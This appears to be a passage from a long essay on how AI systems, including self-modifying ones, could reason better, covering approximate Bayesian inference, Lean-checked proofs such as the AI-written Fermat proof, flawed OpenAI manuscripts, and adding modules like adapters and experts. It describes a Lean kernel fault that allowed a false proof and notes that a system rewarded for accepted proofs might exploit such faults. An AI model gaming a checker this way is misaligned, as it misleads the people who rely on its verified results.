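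A common remedy is to estimate probabilities by simulation. A program with a model of the medical test can simulate 1,000 random people. On average, about 98 of them test positive and 9 of those are ill. That proportion is the right answer, but a single simulation typically misses it by about three percentage points. Reducing the error to a tenth of that takes a hundred times as many simulated people. The method also gets slower as the evidence gets more specific. If a patient has ten independent findings and each occurs in one person in ten, only one simulated person in ten billion will have all ten.

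Better programs begin with one combination of values that fits the evidence and change it step by step, spending more time on the more likely combinations. If such a program stops too early, its answer depends on where it began. This closely resembles anchoring in people, and Lieder and Griffiths use the similarity to explain it.

Another shortcut is to treat pieces of evidence as independent when they are not. A positive test result is ten times as likely for an ill person as for a healthy one, so it multiplies the odds of illness by ten, from 1:99 to 10:99, or about 9%. A second, independent positive result raises them to 100:99, or about 50%. But if the second test always repeats the result of the first, it adds no information and the probability stays at about 9%. A system that assumed independence would then be badly overconfident, even though it applied Bayes' rule correctly at each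 step.

A system also cannot always know how large its errors are. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that even approximating probabilities to within a guaranteed margin is NP-hard in general Bayesian networks. Approximate inference often works well in practice, but its users have to test it on problems like their own.

### Teaching language models to update

A language model can learn to imitate a probability program instead of running one. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Linlu Qiu and colleagues had models recommend flights to a simulated user over several rounds. The user consistently preferred certain features, such as a low price or few stops, but did not state these preferences. After each round the models learned which flight the user wanted, but their recommendations improved much less than Bayes' rule would allow, and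 less than those of human participants.

The researchers then fine-tuned models on the recommendations of a Bayesian program, which kept a probability for every set of preferences and updated the probabilities after each of the user's choices. This worked better than fine-tuning them on the flights the user actually wanted, even though the Bayesian program was often wrong in the early rounds. A plausible reason is that its guesses show what a reasoner should conclude from the evidence so far, while the correct answer depends partly on preferences that nobody could yet have inferred. The fine-tuned models also did better at recommending hotels and products in an online shop, although they had not been trained on either task.

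Training a model on the output of a probability program changes how it weighs evidence, and a system could do this to itself. The fine-tuned model learns to give answers similar to the program's, but unlike the program, it does not apply Bayes' rule in steps that anyone can check. On unfamiliar problems, its answers may no longer resemble the program's.

Two other studies from 2025 tested whether models update coherently without such training. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Sohaib Imran and colleagues compared how pretrained models changed their probabilities after reading evidence with how Bayes' rule said they should change, given the models' own probabilities. Larger and more capable models were more consistent with the rule. In *Martingale Score*, Zhonghao He and colleagues used a consequence of the rule, that the average of the possible later beliefs, weighted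 by how likely each one is, must equal the present belief. In the medical example, 9.81% of people test positive and have a 9.17% chance of illness, while the other 90.19% have a chance of about 0.11%. The weighted average is 1%, the base rate. A good reasoner therefore can't predict which way new evidence will move its belief on average. *Martingale Score* reports that the direction was often predictable for language models. As the models reasoned, they tended to move further in the direction they already leaned.

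The two findings are compatible, because a model may respond well to a single piece of evidence and still become unduly confident over a long chain of reasoning.

### How a proof assistant works

Logic has an advantage over probability because checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one. A proof assistant is a program that makes use of this difference. The most widely used one in recent AI work is Lean, a programming language in which people can state theorems and write proofs.

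Lean treats a proof as a kind of program. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. To prove B, the writer applies this function to a proof of A. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks that the function has this form and that its input is a proof of A. It checks every step this way, down to the axioms, the few statements that Lean accepts without proof. Writing out every step by hand would take far too long, so mathematicians use helper programs that fill in routine steps. Mistakes by these programs, or by a language model that writes the whole proof, don't endanger the result, because the kernel rejects any proof with a faulty step.

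A long proof in Lean can be about as reliable as a short one because Lean's kernel applies the same rules to every step. A human referee who judged each step correctly 99.9% of the time would have only a 37% chance of judging every step correctly in a 1,000-step proof, and almost no chance in a 10,000-step proof. The main remaining risk with Lean is a fault in the kernel. People can reduce that risk by studying the kernel and by checking the proof with a second, separately written kernel.

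The guarantee covers only what passes through the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a fault that the security company's researchers found while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Lean had two versions of a function that extracts part of a text. When asked for a piece starting at an extremely distant position, one version returned an empty text and the other the whole text. An optional command lets a proof rely on the second version, which runs as fast compiled code outside the kernel. By combining the two answers, the researchers proved that an empty text equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which any statement follows.

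Lean's developers fixed the fault within days. Even before the fix, a careful reader could have spotted the false proof, because Lean can list the axioms a proof depends on, and the list included an extra axiom for the compiled code. A system rewarded for accepted proofs might find such faults too, so its users need to check the axioms as well as whether Lean accepts the proof.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

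In August 2026, agents built on Anthropic's Claude wrote the first complete machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof, which was 129 pages long, in 1995. A reviewer had found a serious gap in the version he presented in 1993, two months into checking it. The agents worked from a simplified version of Wiles's argument. According to Anthropic, they finished in 11 days, proving about 29,500 intermediate theorems in 13 million lines of Lean. That is more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean.

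The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. The agents later succeeded on Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University laboratory that helped build it, describes as a tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. The agents could see from this tree which statements still needed proofs and work on many at once. People occasionally commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics except the one-line goal. However, the agents built on Mathlib and adapted 106 files from two earlier human-led projects.

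The finished proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, and two external programs checked it. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who had spent several years leading a project to formalise the theorem, confirmed that the proof uses "no assumptions other than the axioms of mathematics."

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reproduces parts of the agents' reasoning, which is informal. One agent relied on a false claim about the coefficients of certain functions until another agent pointed out the error. On the eighth day, an agent misremembered a number it needed, noticed that a formula contradicted it, and corrected itself. The agents usually checked whether a statement was true before trying to prove it, and they caught several false ones early. Claude kept its ordinary reasoning instead of replacing it with logic. It made guesses, remembered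 things more or less accurately and changed its plans, and Lean accepted only valid proofs.

The proof also shows how much computation and detail formal reasoning requires. The agents produced about six billion tokens, roughly 200,000 for each theorem. The result has about 100,000 lines for every page of Wiles's paper, although much of this is earlier mathematics that Wiles could cite. The effort required has nevertheless fallen very quickly, since mathematicians had expected the work to take years. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) observes that people no longer need to write Lean code themselves, since AI can generate it, and that the proof of Fermat's theorem "hardly caused a stir."

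### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The proof of Fermat's theorem confirmed a result that mathematicians already accepted, but OpenAI has used its models to look for new results. In August 2026 it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* with a Lean proof for every result. On 6 October it released a far larger collection from an unreleased model, and said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was supplying Lean versions of "many of the proofs".

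OpenAI's collection of AI-generated math has 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, which came from about 4,000 problems (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. Only 42% came with a complete Lean proof. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gave about the same share for the main results.

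The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. One had a sign error that invalidated its central argument, and the other two had used its construction. A proof assistant's kernel catches this kind of error, however long the argument is. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), the company also revised 14 other manuscripts, and Buzzard, who looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, found seven of interest and only one with a formal proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he expects some of the proofs without Lean versions to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

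These errors show that a very capable model still makes mistakes when it reasons informally, even in mathematics, where it could in principle have every step checked. They are not evidence against formal methods, since a formal check would have caught at least some of them. The model also needed time to formalise what it had found. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that an earlier solution, to a famous problem about the flow of fluids, took about 88 hours to develop and another 17 hours to formalise and verify.

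### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the formal statement means what people intended. Suppose the household assistant writes a program for paying bills and proves that it never pays the same invoice number twice. If the dentist sends a reminder with a new invoice number, the program will pay the bill again. The proof is correct, but the assistant mistranslated "never pay a bill twice".

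Mathematical translations can go wrong in less obvious ways. In Lean, for example, subtracting one natural number from another has to give a natural number, so 2 − 3 is 0. Anyone who forgets this may state a theorem that is easier than the intended one, or different from it. A statement can also contain contradictory conditions, which make it easy to prove but useless because it applies to nothing.

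The risk is small when the statement is short and uses familiar definitions. Fermat's theorem fits on one line, and a program confirmed that the agents' version matched the one already in Mathlib. Leech and colleagues also see little room for error in the most striking result in the October release, which concerns the Riemann zeta function and its close connection with prime numbers. The formal statement takes only nine lines and uses Mathlib's definition of the function. However, they wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in the collection as a whole matched the original problems.

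Longer statements and proofs have already caused disputes. In September, OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluids in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), together with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the paper's argument. According to Hindustan Times, Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does describe a solution, and OpenAI suggests that its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the theorem is still proved, but the Lean proof is not evidence that the paper's argument is correct.

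The formal statement can also differ from the public claim. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework behind much of particle physics, exists in a precise sense. It described this as part of another of the Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* objects that the official problem description explicitly excludes the weak kind of existence OpenAI's model proved, unless a further argument establishes certain properties of the theory. A later post on the blog, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, complains that the physicists who assessed the material mainly checked whether the Lean code matched the written claims. That check was necessary, but it could not show whether the claims answered the original question.

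A self-modifying system therefore still relies on ordinary judgement to translate statements into formal language. It can have another model compare the formal statement with the original, as the Fermat agents did with each other's statements. But if both models misunderstand the original in the same way, the second will approve the first's wrong translation.

### Questions without agreed axioms

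Mathematicians can rely on Lean because they broadly agree on the axioms, but most everyday questions have no such axioms. Suppose the assistant has to choose between a cheap plumber who is often late and an expensive one who is always on time. It could write down premises about prices, delays and the value of its user's time, and then prove that the expensive plumber is the better choice. But every doubt about the decision would then be a doubt about the premises, which Lean's kernel can't check.

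Formalising the argument can still help by showing exactly which premises the conclusion depends on. It would also remove belief bias, as long as the translation is accurate. It would do much less to reduce omission bias, because people who disagree about causing harm can each give a valid proof from their own axioms.

Probability handles doubtful premises better than logic does, because it lets an AI assistant assign, for example, a 70% chance to a plumber being late. To estimate that chance for a plumber it has never hired, the assistant must decide which other plumbers are comparable. In such cases the formal reasoning is often the easy part, and a system that became perfect at it might make only slightly better decisions.

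### Betting on unproved mathematics

Probability theory also has a gap within mathematics. Leech and colleagues mention an October manuscript about whether any algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions. Its proof depended on two other new, unconfirmed results from the same release. If a mathematician gives each of the three arguments a 90% chance of being correct, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are correct is about 73%.

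It is sensible to be uncertain whether a proof is valid, but standard probability theory doesn't allow it. The theory requires a reasoner to give probability 1 to everything that follows logically from what it already accepts, and whether a proof is valid follows from the rules of logic. The same is true of whether the quintillionth digit of π is a 7. An ideal reasoner would be certain of the answer, but anyone who hasn't done the calculation should give a probability of about 10%.

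Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a standard for this kind of uncertainty in *Logical Induction* (2016), which extends the argument about the rain tickets. Each day the reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 for a ticket on each mathematical statement. The ticket pays 1 if the statement is true, and its price is the reasoner's probability for that statement. A separate program slowly proves theorems, which reveals what some of the tickets are worth. Traders, which are efficient computer programs, buy and sell at the day's prices. A trader exploits the reasoner if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. The possible losses and gains are those consistent with the theorems proved so far. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can exploit it.

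If the reasoner kept charging 5 cents for tickets that each pay a dollar if a particular later digit of π is 7, a trader could keep buying them and win about one time in ten, for an average profit of 5 cents a ticket. To avoid exploitation, the reasoner has to move its prices towards 10 cents, unless some efficient program can predict the digits better than chance. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor also comes to assign high probability to many kinds of provable statements long before the separate program proves them, and that its probabilities become consistent with each other in the limit.

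They also gave an algorithm that meets the standard. Each day it simulates a growing list of traders, limits what each can lose, and searches for prices at which they can together make at most a negligible profit, whichever statements turn out to be true. Such prices always exist if the traders change their orders gradually as prices change.

The algorithm is far too slow for any real use, because it has to simulate more and more traders and search an enormous range of prices. Its guarantees are also about the long run and don't limit how wrong the reasoner may be on any particular day. So no system can call a logical inductor as a tool the way Claude called Lean. A mathematician deciding today whether to build on an unformalised manuscript can check how many of the model's earlier manuscripts turned out to be wrong, but she has to judge for herself which ones are similar enough to count.

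## Adding specialised modules

The agents that proved Fermat's theorem relied on Lean, a specialised program that people had written years earlier, to check their proofs. Sotala expects a digital mind to design such modules for itself. A new module helps only if it does its job better than whatever did it before and does not disrupt the rest of the system.

### What counts as a module

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor described modules as mental systems that typically work fast and automatically, have a fixed place in the brain and do not use information from the rest of the mind. He also presumed that they were innate. Critics often treated this list as a definition, which Fodor had not intended, and argued that a process that lacked one of these features could not be a module.

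The anthropologist Clark Barrett and the psychologist Robert Kurzban reject that test in *Modularity in Cognition* (2006). They define a module by its function, which includes what form of information it accepts and what it does with it. For example, a system that estimates how many objects are in view can only use a scene that the brain has already divided into objects. Even the logical rule "if A then B; A; therefore B" is specialised in this sense, because it applies to any subject but only works on statements of the form "if … then".

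A module defined this way does not have to be innate. Nobody is born able to read, and Barrett and Kurzban suggest that reading uses brain systems that evolved to identify objects. A module also does not have to be in one place. The household assistant's module for repair times could consist of some code in its scaffold, a table of old bills on another computer and a few thousand weights scattered through its model.

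The definition is so broad that nearly every working part of a mind qualifies. Barrett and Kurzban accept this and consider it more useful to ask what operations a system performs than whether it is modular. For a self-modifying AI, the useful question is likewise whether a new part would do a particular job better.

### Why specialised parts can do better

Sotala argues that a problem may have infinitely many possible solutions, so a mind has to be predisposed to look in the right places. Suppose the household assistant is looking for a name in a list of a million. If the list has no order, the assistant may have to check every entry. If the list is alphabetical, the assistant can compare the name with the middle entry, discard the half that can't contain it, and repeat. This takes at most 20 comparisons, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. The faster method relies on the list being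 in order, so it may miss a name that somebody has added at the end out of order.

Psychologists have proposed many such specialised parts in people, including one for detecting cheats. In a version of the Wason card task, the rule is that anyone who has worked for 15 years receives a pension. People who imagine themselves as the worker look for employers who withhold a pension, while those who imagine themselves as the employer look for workers who got one without earning it. This fits a cheat detector better than general logic, since the rule is the same in both cases. But the language models that Lampinen and colleagues tested also did better with realistic rules, although nobody had built a cheat detector into them, so either the advantage doesn't require such a module or training can produce one.

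Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO, from the late 1970s and early 1980s, was an early attempt at something like Sotala's module for making modules. It stored its rules of thumb as program code, so it could create new rules, change old ones and test them. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeats Schmidhuber's 1987 criticism that EURISKO's success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules.

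### A sense for program code

Yudkowsky's proposed "codic cortex" would let an AI perceive code the way the visual cortex lets people perceive objects. Sotala connects the idea to a remark by the software engineer Fred Brooks that people can't visualise software as they can a building, because any diagram shows only a small part of it.

Yudkowsky's test case is the Fibonacci sequence 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. A recursive program computes a number by calling itself twice, once for each of the two numbers before it. An iterative program starts with the pair 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces a pair (a, b) with (b, a + b). The two programs look different, but a mind with a sense for code should see them as the same.

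People see a blue cup as the same blue at noon and at sunset, even though it reflects different light. In the Fibonacci programs, the relation between neighbouring numbers also stays constant. If the iterative program's pair holds two neighbours in the sequence, the next pair does too, so every step produces the number that the recursive program would return.

The programs do differ in speed. For the number in position 30, counting from zero, the recursive program makes about 2.7 million calls because it keeps recomputing the same values, while the iterative one needs 30 steps. An AI looking for faster versions of its own procedures needs to notice this difference. Its sense for code would therefore have to perceive both what the programs have in common and how they differ, as people can see that two cups have the same shape but different sizes.

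*What is a codic cortex?*, a post from an early mailing list, describes a codic cortex as a module that "doesn't write code. It sees code." An AI would notice features of a program, then form a concept such as tic-tac-toe, and only then imagine code that fits it. An optimising compiler, which rewrites programs to run faster, would share some features with a codic cortex but would not be one.

The comparison with vision may not go very far. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *sensory modality for code* points out that vision exploits the repetitiveness of physical objects, since one square foot of a house wall is much like the next. In program code, however, changing a single minus sign to a plus can change every result. Yudkowsky wrote in a 2006 mailing-list post that many of his opinions had changed since the paper in which he set out the idea, although he still thought the paper a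 decent hypothesis about human intelligence.

No sense for code could recognise every pair of equivalent programs. Suppose program P prints nothing, Q runs P and then prints 1, and R runs forever without printing anything. Q and R behave alike exactly when P never finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can always determine whether a program will finish, so none can always determine whether two programs are equivalent. Yudkowsky didn't ask for a sense that could do this, and he thought that one which worked equally well on all possible code would probably be extracting the wrong features, because human vision works only on the kinds of scene people encounter.

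### How well models recognise equivalent programs

Language models have no part designed for this purpose, but researchers have tested them on Yudkowsky's question. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) even illustrates its test with a recursive and an iterative Fibonacci program. The researchers gave 17 models 2,400 pairs of programs, half of them equivalent, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, was right on 78.0% of all pairs and 84.2% of those in which the two programs might solve the same problem by different algorithms.

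Renaming the variables as well made the algorithmic pairs barely harder, so the models were not relying mainly on matching names. But they often mistook a large change in structure for a change in behaviour. On programs for graphics processors, o3-mini recognised only 27.5% of the equivalent pairs, compared with 90.5% of the non-equivalent ones. It also missed small changes that mattered. When the researchers removed a line that makes parallel parts of a program wait for each other, it judged the programs equivalent until given a hint.

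Some of the errors may be due to the test itself. For the algorithmic pairs, Li and colleagues treated two programs as equivalent if a programming-contest website had accepted both. The website runs each program on a limited number of inputs, and *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025) observes that passing such tests shows only that programs agree on those inputs.

Newer models do much better on small edits. *SCRBench* (Saghatchian, Mahzoun et al., 2026) applied one to five automatic changes to short Python programs, such as renaming a variable or swapping "and" with "or". Qwen3-235B correctly judged whether the two versions behaved the same for 99.69% of the pairs. *SCRBench* also tested whether models could identify the edit that changed a program's behaviour and reconstruct the sequence of edits. Mistral-Small-24B was 94.71% accurate on equivalence but identified the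 responsible edit only 54.44% of the time. The best model reconstructed the exact sequence in only 39.27% of cases, and no model managed more than 1.11% after five edits.

Qwen3's results also show how much it depended on written reasoning.

| Question | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Are the programs equivalent? | 88.0% | 99.6% |
| The same, after five edits | 79.3% | 99.3% |
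| Which edit changed the behaviour? | 43.5% | 93.5% |
| The same, after five edits | 18.2% | 91.3% |

A person sees that two cups are the same colour without working it out. Qwen3 had to work through the code to find the edit that mattered, which is more like a programmer's careful reading than like perception. If careful reading gives the right answer, Qwen3 may hardly need a codic cortex. But reading is slow, and an AI with a million-line scaffold could not reason at length about every pair of functions in it.

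Equivalence is harder to judge between programs that people wrote independently than between a program and an automatically edited version of it. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (2026) compares human-written programs in C++, Java and Python and examines 81 cases in which models consistently misjudged equivalence. The models lacked relevant knowledge, drew a conclusion too early or misunderstood what part of the code did.

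### Writing a tool

The simplest way for an AI to give itself a new part is to write a program and call it when needed. *LLM Agents Making Agent Tools* (Wölflein et al., 2025) describes ToolMaker, a system that turns published scientific code into tools for language models. Given a short description of a task and a link to the code, ToolMaker installs the code, writes a function that performs the task, runs it, and fixes any errors. It produced correct tools for 12 of 15 tasks, many of them medical, while a general coding agent succeeded on three.

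In this experiment, people chose the task and scientists had already written the central method, so the AI designed only the connection between them. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents went further by deciding that they needed a better file editor and then writing one. This comes closest to Sotala's idea of a mind that designs its own modules. A tool is also easy to inspect and delete, and adding one doesn't change the model's weights.

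But many everyday judgements are difficult to write as a program. A program that looks for the word "urgent" in a letter would miss a request for a signature by five o'clock. A model can judge whether the letter is urgent by reading it, and an adapter can make a small model better at this.

### Adding an adapter

The small additional matrices that Gao and colleagues trained with LoRA are an example of an adapter. If W is one of a network's original matrices, the matrix with the adapter is

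W + BA.

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 numbers. In an adapter of rank 8, A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns. Together they contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as W. A reduces an input x to eight numbers, and B turns these into a correction to the output Wx. The correction is always a combination of B's eight columns, which is often enough for a narrow task. Removing BA restores the original matrix exactly.

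Engineers usually train an adapter on examples. In *Program-as-Weights*, Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues (2026) trained a model to produce one from a description of the task. A first model with four billion weights rewrites the description and adds a few examples. A second model reads the result and outputs proportions for mixing a stock of ready-made matrices. For each kind of matrix in the target network, the stock contains 64 versions of A and 64 of B, and the adapter uses a weighted sum of them. The second model chooses about 25,000 proportions, which determine about 38.5 million adapter weights. The target network is Qwen3-0.6B, a small model whose weights never change.

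The small model gave exactly the expected answer in 9.84% of tests with only a written instruction, and in 73.78% with the adapters. Qwen3-32B, about fifty times as large, scored 68.70% with written instructions. The comparison favours the adapters, because the model that produces them had trained on millions of examples from the same collection, though not on the tasks in the test. On 1,618 user-submitted tasks, the two systems scored about the same, at 50.68% and 51.85%.

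A model also wrote an ordinary Python function for each of 100 tasks. On 33 of them, the function failed all four test examples, while the adapters got 63.6% of those examples right. This shows that some tasks suit an adapter much better than a program, but not that adapters are better in general, because the comparison includes only tasks on which Python had failed.

People designed the form of these adapters and the stock of matrices, while a model chose the contents of each adapter. The model was adding a part to another network, but a system that contained both could give itself a new adapter without a training run. Unlike a tool written in Python, the adapter would consist of millions of numbers that nobody can read.

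### Adding an expert

In a mixture of experts, some layers of a network contain several alternative sets of weights, called experts, and a small component called a router chooses which of them process each token. This lets the network store many specialised skills without using all its weights on every token. For a token with hidden state h, the router computes a score rᵢ · h for each expert i, where rᵢ is a learned vector. It sends the token to the experts with the highest scores and combines their outputs.

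Normally engineers train the experts and the router together, so adding an expert later would mean training them all again. FlexOlmo, which Weijia Shi and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI presented in 2025, avoids this. Each new expert trains separately alongside a frozen copy of a shared public model, so it learns to work with that model's hidden states. Each expert also has its own vector rᵢ, which the researchers add to the router. They combined experts for fields such as mathematics, code and news into a model with 37 billion weights that uses 20 billion for each token. On average over 31 tests, it scored 41% higher in relative terms than the public model alone.

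People chose the fields, collected the texts and designed the router. An AI could follow the same procedure if it had the data and computing power, but it would first have to notice which field it was weak in.

### Joining a second network

A system can also keep two complete networks and train connections between them. In *Cache-to-Cache* (2025), Tianyu Fu and colleagues did this with pairs of language models. As a model reads a text, it stores a set of numbers for each token so that it can refer back to earlier words. They trained a small network to convert the first model's stored numbers into the form the second model uses and merge them with the second model's own. A learned switch in each layer determines whether that layer uses the added information. The training did not change the weights of either model.

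The joined systems were about 8.5% to 10.5% more accurate on average than the individual models. Again, people chose the networks and designed the connections. Of these methods, this one is the most like adding a codic cortex, because the second network can pass on its whole reading of a text instead of a short answer. To try to add a sense for code, an AI could train a separate network on programs and connect it, although nobody knows whether the result would be anything like seeing.

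### A shared format

Two parts can work together only if each can use what the other produces. For example, a weather program might report a wind speed as "12", meaning metres per second, to an assistant that expects kilometres per hour. The assistant would then leave the garden furniture out in a strong wind, although both parts had worked correctly. When the added module is a tool, a programmer or a model can prevent this by writing the unit next to the number.

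The hidden states of neural networks have no such labels. One network may represent each token with 1,024 numbers and another with 4,096. Even if the lengths match, the fifth number in one network has no particular relation to the fifth in the other, since a network's units can change places without affecting its behaviour.

Ren and colleagues describe natural language as the shared interface of modern agents. It avoids this problem because every language model can read it. But putting information into words takes time and loses detail. If a model has not resolved an ambiguous sentence, its hidden states may contain both readings, while its written summary may include only one. Fu and colleagues' joined models were about 3% to 5% more accurate than the same models exchanging text, and about twice as fast.

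Direct connections require more work as a system grows. If ten networks each need a separate converter for every other network, the system needs 90 converters. With one common format, it needs 20, one into the format and one out of it for each network. Retraining a network can also change what its hidden states represent, so its converters may need retraining too. Text is less efficient, but a new module can use it immediately.

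### Knowing when to use a part

A good module can make a system worse if the system uses it on the wrong inputs. Suppose the assistant adds a module for foreign invoices, which make up 10 of every 100 letters. The module raises accuracy on those from 50% to 90%, so the assistant handles 4 more letters correctly. On other letters, the module is right only 40% of the time, while the assistant was right 95% of the time without it. If the assistant recognises every foreign invoice but also sends the module a tenth of the other 90 letters, it gets about 5 more of those wrong (9 × 0.55) and does worse overall than it did without the module. The module improves overall accuracy only if the assistant misdirects fewer than about 8% of the other letters.

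Choosing the right module gets harder as the number of modules grows. In *RAG-MCP* (2025), Tiantian Gan and Qiyao Sun found that a model given descriptions of every available tool picked the right one only 13.62% of the time. When a search program first selected the most relevant descriptions, accuracy rose to 43.13%. A model may also fail to use a helpful tool, as Christian and Mazor's models did when they could have sent a blinded question to a fresh copy of themselves.

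Fodor objected that if every part of a mind handles only one kind of information, some other part has to sort the information first, and that part must be able to handle every kind. Barrett and Kurzban answer with the example of enzymes. Many different enzymes share the same mixture, but each binds only to molecules that fit its shape, so nothing has to sort the molecules in advance. Similarly, light and sound both reach the eyes and ears, but each organ responds to only one of them.

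FlexOlmo's experts work partly like enzymes, since each has a vector rᵢ that matches some hidden states better than others. But the router still compares the experts' scores, and an expert whose scores are generally too high will receive tokens that others would handle better. Matching is also simpler for enzymes, because a molecule either fits or it doesn't. A letter that mentions a foreign hotel, a refund and a legal deadline could reasonably go to three different modules.

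### Interference with old skills

A neural network that learns something new often loses an older skill, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated this in 1989 by training a small network to add 1 to other numbers and then to add 2. The network rapidly lost the first set of sums as it learned the second. SEAL's models had the same problem when they trained on one passage after another.

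A network can forget an old skill while learning a new one even when it has room to store both. For example, suppose a network with two inputs and two weights, whose output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, has learned to answer 2 when both inputs are 1, using w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1. It is then trained to answer 3 when the first input is 1 and the second is 0. Only w₁ affects this answer, so training raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ at 1. The network now gives 4 for the old problem. The weights 3 and −1 would solve both problems, but training on the new example alone doesn't change w₂.

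If the old example stays in the training data, the optimizer finds 3 and −1. This is why engineers mix old examples with new ones, but an AI may no longer have the data from which it learned its old skills. Another remedy, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered earlier:

new error + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

Here θᵢ* is the old value of weight i, Fᵢ estimates its importance for the old skill, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the small network, both weights were equally important. If the penalty is exactly as strong as the pull of the new example, w₁ stops at 2 and w₂ stays at 1. The network then outputs 3 instead of 2 for the old problem and 2 instead of 3 for the new one. The penalty reduces forgetting but also limits learning, because it penalises changes to each weight separately, even when a change in one would make up for a change in the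 other.

Adding a separate module, such as an adapter, avoids much of the forgetting that retraining causes because the original weights stay unchanged. But an adapter changes the network's behaviour on every input while it is active, so it can still impair an old skill. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Dan Biderman and colleagues found that models trained on programming and mathematics with adapters kept more of their earlier abilities than fully retrained models, but generally learned less. Switching an adapter off fully restores the old skill, provided the system can tell when to do so.

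### Parts that fail in combination

Two modules that each pass their own tests can still fail on a problem that needs both. Suppose one adapter has learned who is married to whom and another has learned who lives where. To find where Anna's husband lives, a model has to get his name using the first adapter and then his home using the second. Mei-Yen Chen and colleagues tested adapters on artificial problems of this kind in 2025. They found that averaging the adapters' weights, or choosing between adapters for each problem, often failed to connect the facts.

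Averaging two adapters can weaken both without creating the missing step. If a router chooses a single adapter for each question, the model has access to only one of the two facts. The failures were especially common when the model had seen little similar material in its original training, which is when a new module would be most useful.

Training connections between two models can let them combine their abilities. *LLM Augmented LLMs* (2024), by Rachit Bansal and colleagues at Google, gives an example. A small model had memorised the numbers that many code words stood for, and a larger one could do arithmetic but didn't know the code. Each model alone solved fewer than 1% of sums written in code words. After the researchers trained connections between them on examples of such sums, the pair solved about 84%. The connections had to learn how to use the two abilities together, so a system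 that adds a module will probably also need training on problems that require both new and existing abilities.

Nobody can test every combination of modules in a large system. Twenty modules form 190 pairs and more than a million possible groups. A new module that works well with each of the others individually may still fail when three of them handle the same document.

### Sutton's objection

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that researchers have repeatedly overvalued specialised designs. Building their own understanding of a problem into a program helps at first, but general methods that can use more computation eventually perform better. In 1997 a chess computer beat the world champion mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions, which dismayed researchers who had tried to give programs a human understanding of chess. In speech recognition,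 statistical methods overtook programs that contained detailed knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton concluded that AI should rely on search and learning, the two general methods that seem to keep improving with more computation.

The history of equivalence checking fits his argument. Nobody built a codic cortex into language models, yet their accuracy on *EquiBench* ranged from 50.7% for a model with three billion weights to 78.0% for o3-mini. Larger models within the same family generally did better. Written reasoning, which also uses more computation, helped Qwen3 more than any specialised module that researchers have tried on this task.

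One reply is that general learning produces specialised parts without anyone designing them. In *The LLM Language Network* (2025), Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues looked in 18 language models for units that respond more strongly to sentences than to lists of meaningless words. Switching off a small share of these units severely damaged the models' language abilities, while switching off the same number of random units did not. In some models but not others, the researchers also found similar groups of units for reasoning and for understanding other people's thoughts. Learning therefore produces some specialised parts, but perhaps not all those that psychologists have proposed in people.

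Sutton's argument is strongest against a codic cortex whose features programmers choose in advance. It is weaker against a system that learns which modules it needs, because Sutton wanted AI to make its own discoveries rather than contain the ones we have made. But such a system would still have to decide whether to use computation on a new module or on more training for the whole network.

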